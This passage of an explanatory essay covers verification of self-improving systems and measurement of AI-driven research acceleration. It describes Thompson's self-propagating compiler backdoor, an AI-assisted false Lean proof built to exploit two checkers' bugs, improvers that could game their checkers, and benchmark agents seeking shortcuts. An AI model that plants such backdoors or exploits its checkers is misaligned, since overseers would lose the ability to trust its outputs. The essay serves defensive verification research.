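if Level n accepts a proof of φ, then a Level 1 proof of φ exists.

Suppose a new checker lets users go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. Level 1 has no such rule, but it has the axiom "not-A or A". Applying Cut to "A or B" and "not-A or A" gives "B or A", so the new step abbreviates two old ones. A fidelity proof has to show that every use of every new kind of step can be expanded into old steps like this.

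Moore explains in *Milawa* that the program doesn't have to generate the long, expanded proof, because Davis proved that it exists. If each step stood for ten steps at the level below, one Level 11 step would replace 10 billion Level 1 steps.

Davis used Level 11 to find the fidelity proofs before anyone had reason to trust it. He then translated them so that Level 1 could check the proof about Level 2, Level 2 could check the proof about Level 3, and so on. Using Level 11 this way was safe because a faulty search program can fail to find a proof, but it can't make a sound checker accept a bad one. An improver could likewise write the proof for its own replacement, as long as it can't change the checker.

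Löb's theorem doesn't block these proofs, because fidelity requires only that a Level 1 proof of φ exists, not that φ is true. Milawa's design then treats φ as a theorem, and people have to justify that last step by trusting Level 1. Level 11 can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove with enough time and memory, so the ten replacements only make proofs shorter.

### From the rules to the machine code

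Milawa could still accept a false statement if Level 1's rules were wrong, if its code didn't follow them, or if the software running that code had a bug. Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, addressed all three with HOL4, a separate theorem prover. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, the 2,000 lines of Lisp code that everything else depends on, follows that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about a Lisp system of 7,500 lines of machine code to show that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on that system.

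This leaves a much shorter list of assumptions. HOL4 and its axioms have to be sound, the formal description of the processor has to match the real one, and the operating system and hardware must not interfere. Even a fully verified processor design couldn't rule out a manufacturing fault. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Milawa will find any proofs.

### Reflection in higher-order logic

Milawa's fidelity proofs show only that a proof of φ exists. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) took the further step of concluding that φ is true, which the agent whose successor might press a button could not do. They worked in HOL4, which uses higher-order logic (HOL), a logic that can make statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects.

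They added a large cardinal axiom, which states that a very large kind of infinite set exists. This let them construct a model of HOL inside HOL, meaning a collection of mathematical objects in which all of HOL's axioms hold. Anything provable in HOL is true in that model. For a given statement φ, their program proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, and so produces the theorem "if φ is provable, then φ". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar had earlier built a model of HOL from a model of set theory, and the new work obtained the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

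The theorem covers only proofs in HOL without the new axiom, so an agent could use it to approve only a successor with weaker axioms, as in the descending series of systems. Fallenstein and Kumar also show how an infinite series of large cardinals would support model polymorphism. This technique for verifying systems that replace themselves is similar to the parametric polymorphism described earlier. They provide the logical tools for such a system, but they do not build an agent that uses them to approve and install its own successor.

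### A fault that is no longer in the source

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so developers use each version to build the next. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how this lets a fault survive after someone has removed it from the source.

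Suppose an attacker adds two instructions to a compiler's source. The first makes the compiler insert a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The second makes it insert both instructions whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this version, then deletes both instructions from the source. Someone could now read every line of source for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, but the compiled compiler would still insert both instructions into the next version.

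Thompson also gave a harmless example. Programmers write a certain invisible character as \v, and the source of an early compiler had to specify the character's numeric code, 11. Once a version had been compiled from that source, the developers could change the source to define \v as \v. Every later version still uses 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

A self-modifying agent faces the same problem if its old version builds its new one. A reviewer who reads the new version's code still relies on the tools that turned that code into a running program. In language-model agents, most of the behaviour also comes from the model's weights, which nobody can read as source code.

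### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test for such hidden faults. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler built itself from source that is available for inspection. The test uses a second compiler that other people developed independently:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the independent compiler. Call the result X.
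2. Use X to compile the same source again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler's machine code, bit for bit.

X will usually differ from the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same machine code. But if both translations are faithful, X and the suspect compiler will behave the same way, so they should produce identical output from the same source. The second compilation is necessary because it produces the outputs that can be compared.

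| Suspect compiler | Independent compiler | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Matches its source | Translates the source correctly | Identical |
| Has a hidden fault | Translates the source correctly | Different |
| Matches its source | Has a fault that affects this source | Usually different |
| Has a hidden fault | Has the same hidden fault | Identical |

Wheeler formally proves that identical results mean the suspect compiler matches its source, under certain assumptions. The independent compiler has to translate this particular source correctly, though it can have bugs elsewhere. Compilation has to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. The testers also need the right source and settings, and a trustworthy computer and comparison program.

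Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted, and the comparison detected the corruption. This matters because passing a test that has never caught a fault is weak evidence that there is no fault. On a small C compiler, the outputs at first differed for reasons other than tampering, including a bug in how the compiler stored certain numbers. The largest trial tested GCC, a widely used industrial compiler, with Intel's compiler as the independent one, and produced machine code identical to GCC's own, bit for bit.

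So everything in that copy of GCC came from its source code. The source could still contain a bug or a back door, but it was now worth reading to look for one.

A proof can fill the same gap. The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a version of the language ML, proved it correct in HOL4 and then ran it on its own source inside HOL4's logic. This gave them machine code that was proven correct, without relying on an older compiler to translate it. They still relied on HOL4, whose own machine code came from an ordinary compiler.

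### When a proof has the wrong specification

Milawa relies on the old checker's proof about the new one, while diverse double-compiling relies on agreement with something made independently, so they fail for different reasons.

A proof covers only what its specification requires. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in increasing order, but not to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and every sound checker will accept the proof that it does. Adding more checkers doesn't help, because they all check the proof against the same incomplete specification.

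Mathematicians now regularly face a version of this problem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. The post argues that such code is important evidence, but that AI-written code needs further tests first, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

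A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes such a difference in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem stated in Lean, but it doesn't verify a written argument that takes a different route. Similarly, a proof about a formal model of a new improver isn't evidence about the improver's code unless someone has shown that the code matches the model.

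*Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in the Lean Language Reference, recommends protecting the theorem's statement when the proof comes from an untrusted source, such as an AI whose output nobody has reviewed. The user writes the statement in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks that it proves exactly that statement, and can run it through an independent checker as well as Lean's own. People still have to check that the statement means what they intended.

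### When checkers share a fault, or an attacker combines two

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. If one tenth of each checker's errors come from a fault they share, both will accept about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. A third checker with the same fault would barely lower that rate.

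Even two checkers with unrelated faults give less protection against someone who is looking for those faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that made that check but had a different bug. The proof had been built to exploit both bugs, so multiplying the two checkers' error rates, as if it were a random false proof, would have been misleading. An improver that searches for edits its checkers will accept can cause the same problem without anyone intending it.

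Shortly after the false proof appeared, Paulson (2026) questioned the value of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, saying he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes were found through a deliberate search, they show that an independent checker can catch such errors, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

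Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that later discoveries had mixed results. Every fault in the table could be used to prove a false statement.

| Fault in Lean's official system | Did nanoda protect against it? |
|---|---|
| Answers to some comparisons depended on the order of earlier ones | Yes, it rejected both known exploits |
| A faulty test of whether an expression was a proposition | No, it accepted the false proof too |
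| A memory counter could overflow | Yes, because it didn't use the same underlying software |

How a checker was written gives some indication of which faults it might share with others. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page warns that lean4lean, another checker, comes directly from the official kernel's code and isn't really independent. lean4lean did have the bug behind the false Collatz proof, but Lean's developers believe it doesn't have the proposition bug, which nanoda shared despite being a separate program. Separate authorship is therefore useful evidence of independence, but it doesn't prove it.

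### Combining proof and agreement in Lean

Testing is particularly bad at catching these faults. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that they are rare and usually occur where the developer never thought of the possible error, so nobody writes a test for it. Trying to prove a checker correct makes people examine those places. Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, reports that this work had already exposed one such bug, and de Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the Collatz bug too.

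In October 2026, Lean's developers released con-leche, a proof checker with a finished proof of consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming the set theory is itself consistent.

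As in Milawa, an older checker, here Lean's official kernel, checked the proof about the new one. That kernel had just turned out to have several faults, so it could have accepted a flawed proof. However, the Lean Kernel Arena, which compares checkers for Lean, includes con-leche's own code among its test files, and nanoda and many other checkers accept it. A fault in the official kernel alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

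Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that built it had a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The proof covers the algorithm but not the compilers, so the two versions deliberately share an algorithm and use different compilers. A good general rule is that a second checker should differ from the first in the parts the proof doesn't cover.

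Lean users can now run one command that rechecks their work with the official kernel and four others. The Arena adds something like an anchor, a set of 97 invalid proofs for checkers to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. In late November 2026, con-leche accepted none of the invalid proofs, though it returned no verdict on three. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to help check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared that month. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

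### How far this carries to learned checkers

A learned checker, such as a language model that reviews papers, has no complete specification, because nobody can write a formula for "accept only good papers". Developers therefore can't write a full fidelity proof for it, but they could still prove useful facts about the ordinary code around the model, such as that the improver can't change the recorded answers.

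Milawa requires that a new checker accept only what the old one could already justify. A simple equivalent is for the system to accept an edit only if both the old and new checkers accept it. In the earlier example, the old checker accepted 90 good edits and 45 bad ones out of 1,000, and the better checker accepted 99 good and 9 bad. If the two disagree as little as possible, requiring both leaves 90 good edits and 9 bad ones. This rejects 36 bad edits that the old checker alone would have accepted, and the system doesn't need to trust the new checker. But it can never recover the nine good edits that only the new checker accepts. Milawa avoids this loss because its first checker can, in principle, accept every theorem the later ones can.

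Diverse double-compiling has no close equivalent for trained models, because retraining a model on the same data usually gives different weights, even if only the random starting values change. Developers could compare the models' verdicts instead, but two sound models will disagree on many cases, and those disagreements can hide a rare fault. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 random comparisons. Thompson's fault acted on only two programs, so only an exact comparison could be expected to reveal it.

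Independence is also harder to arrange. The four paper reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine experiments all ran on one language model, which is rather like testing a compiler with a copy of itself. Models from different companies would be better, but they may have learned similar mistakes from similar text. An evaluator can estimate how many faults two models share by comparing their errors on cases with known answers. If each model is wrong on 10 percent of the cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 percent. If both are wrong on 6 percent, the second model's agreement is much weaker evidence that the first is right than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

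## Judging changes to the research process of an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory that uses its current models to build the next ones is also changing how it makes later changes. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly writing over 80 percent of the code the company adopted, according to Chen, Wang and Qu in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were running agents for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. Some of this work goes into training methods and the tests used to decide which ideas enter the next model.

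Suppose a laboratory's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index. A model that scores 15 points higher after a year is a better product of an unchanged process. If the laboratory then adopts AI research tools and its models gain 30 points a year with the same staff and computing power, its process has improved. The improvement is recursive only if the better models speed up research even more and raise the rate again, to perhaps 40 or 50 points a year.

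### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included training metrics, the computing power used for training, forecasts and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

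Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth of this score since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
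| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to model task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The second row is therefore a better guide to how much we can learn from the benchmark data. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which also drew on evidence that METR could not publish. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where a benchmark can grade the result.

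METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before, this means Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

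Readers can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible commercial concern, but outsiders would need these figures to separate AI's contribution from everything else. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

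According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but METR's assessment suggests that it had already done so. No available measurement is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so a rule with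 a sharp cut-off has to specify who decides when the estimate is this close.

### The missing control

A frozen-improver control would require a second Anthropic, with the same staff, computing power and ideas, that had kept using the AI tools of October 2025. Nobody can create one, so METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past, and much besides its AI tools had also changed.

Hiring is one example. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring during the earlier period, so the old rate already includes steady growth in staff. Hiring could explain a doubling only if it sped up or the new staff were unusually productive. The same is true of the computing power used for experiments, which METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't necessarily cover.

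New training methods are a stronger rival explanation. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models were introduced. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later, so the same kind of training may explain its speedup too.

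Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found an acceleration on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Several changes came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when models are used, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them. The fourth measure, built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions. If so, part of a rise in a benchmark index can come from training that suits the benchmarks.

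Progress may instead have made one large jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a line of more capable models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this reading, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, though the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

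These explanations predict different growth rates. On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If the cause was a new training method, growth should stay near 29 points a year or slow down as the method's benefits run out. If the cause was AI's help with research, growth should rise further as the models improve, unless something else becomes the bottleneck. Another year of data would therefore do more to distinguish the explanations than a finer analysis of the present data.

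### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that this is consistent with progress that is only twice as fast.

The argument has two steps. Models improve because laboratories use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. If each source originally supplied half of the progress, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve 3 times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

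rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling this rate takes 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 to account for ideas getting harder to find, though much higher or lower values are also plausible.

The agreement between 10 and 12 only weakly supports either figure. If algorithms had originally supplied two thirds of the progress, the first step would give 2.5 and the second about 6. The polls are also weak evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The calculation does show that a large gain in researchers' speed can produce a much smaller gain in the laboratory's progress.

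The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown a lot. It adds that easily gathered figures, such as the amount of code written, are hard to interpret because nobody knows how closely they track research progress.

### Tests of research skill

Benchmarks avoid many of these problems because they can hold everything except the agent's work fixed. Scale AI's RSI Bench (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*) has 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research, from choosing training data to building better evaluators. The agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. A hidden test measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the agent has closed. If the baseline solves 11 percent of problems and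 the agent's version solves 74 percent, the agent has closed (74 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 71 percent, of the gap.

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap on average. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

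A low score on this scale can represent a valuable improvement, because a perfect score is not always achievable. Suppose a pre-training baseline has a loss of 3.0, a perfect score means a loss of zero, and doubling the computing power lowers the loss by 0.1. An agent that lowers the loss by 0.2 has closed only about 7 percent of the gap, but matching that result with the old method would take four times the computing power. The improvement would be very valuable to a laboratory if it held at full scale.

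*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on training algorithms, because a better algorithm improves every later model trained with it. An agent has four hours on one chip to rewrite the training code in a research project. The evaluators then run the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and compare the resulting model with one that the original code produced on the same budget. This is a fair test of a change to the process that makes models.

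A score of 0.1 means that the new code did as well as the original, and 1.0 is the best possible result. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the project worse. Most submissions only adjusted things like settings and the length of training, without changing how the model learns. The 122 that did change how it learns averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest. Changing the learning method may not explain the higher average, because agents using more reasoning effort were much more likely to change it and may also have done better work in general.

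Agents also struggled with open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged that the agents had made little progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes plans to repeat the exercise regularly.

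All three tests measure skill at research tasks, but not whether one improvement speeds up later ones, because the agent that does the research never benefits from its own discoveries. Measuring that would require training a successor with the improved method and giving it the same research tasks. But a model that trains in 12 hours on one chip is far too weak to do AI research, so the successor would need a training run close to full scale. The test is easier when an edit changes only the code around a model, as in AIDE². The paper on that system, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an agent's gains in research efficiency.

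### Why both readings can be right

METR measured a whole laboratory, including its people, while the benchmarks measure agents working mostly alone. A laboratory can work much faster with agents that would fail as independent researchers. Suppose a project takes ten days, with one spent deciding what to try, five writing the code and four waiting for training runs. If agents write the code ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days, which is 1.8 times as fast, even though a person still makes every decision. The same agents could score close to zero on a test of inventing new methods.

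The low scores on research tasks are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, which doesn't show that agents can improve AI without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. The example also shows why a speed-up can stall. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would still take five days, so speeding it up further would depend on faster decisions and shorter or fewer training runs.

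Cotra says that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's data are good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and moderate evidence that AI is a large part of the reason. But they are only weak evidence that the acceleration will compound, with each generation of models speeding up the next, because they show a single change of pace with several possible causes.

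### What a laboratory could record now

A laboratory could create a partial control by keeping an older model available and randomly assigning some projects to use it instead of the newest one. Suppose about two thirds of projects take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical time. About 20 projects with each model would then give an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in speed. The same chance of detecting a 20 percent speed-up would require about 300 projects with each. The comparison would probably understate the full effect of AI, because teams with the older model would still use code and methods that the newest model had improved elsewhere.

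Researchers also adapt to restrictions. When OpenAI limited work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026, computing power for training them fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but greater use of other models offset about 85 percent of the fall. The laboratory would therefore have to log what each team used as well as what it was assigned.

The laboratory could also save its complete training recipe every few months, then later train models of several sizes with the old and new recipes and measure how much computing power each recipe needs to reach the same score. If one year's changes halved the computing power needed and the next year's halved it twice more, algorithmic progress would have doubled in speed. This measurement separates the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. It doesn't show who or what found the improvements, so the laboratory should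 also record who proposed each change to the recipe, who wrote it, who decided to keep it and how much it helped.

Epoch AI has published a list of over sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Recording the human hours spent on each task every quarter would show whether people were becoming the bottleneck in any of them. OpenAI already tracks how often people have to step in, and found that they had done so at least once in over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

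The date when staff get each new model also matters, since they may use it for months before the public sees it. Before that date, the laboratory could write down how much it expects the model to speed up research and how soon. dprkay guesses that improvements to pre-training take three to six months to show up in finished models. AI would be a much more convincing explanation if the pace of progress repeatedly rose after staff got new models, with about the predicted delay, and not after bursts of hiring or new computing power.

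Since AI systems now help write evaluations, the laboratory also needs some tests that no model helped create or choose. These should be hard enough to last several years, because Anthropic's current benchmarks are running out of difficult tasks.

Finally, the laboratory could give the full records to an outside evaluator and agree on a date for publishing them. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders see industrial work on self-improvement only through what laboratories choose to publish. Details that would help a competitor today will probably help much less in two years, but they would still let others check whether METR's 80 percent was about right.
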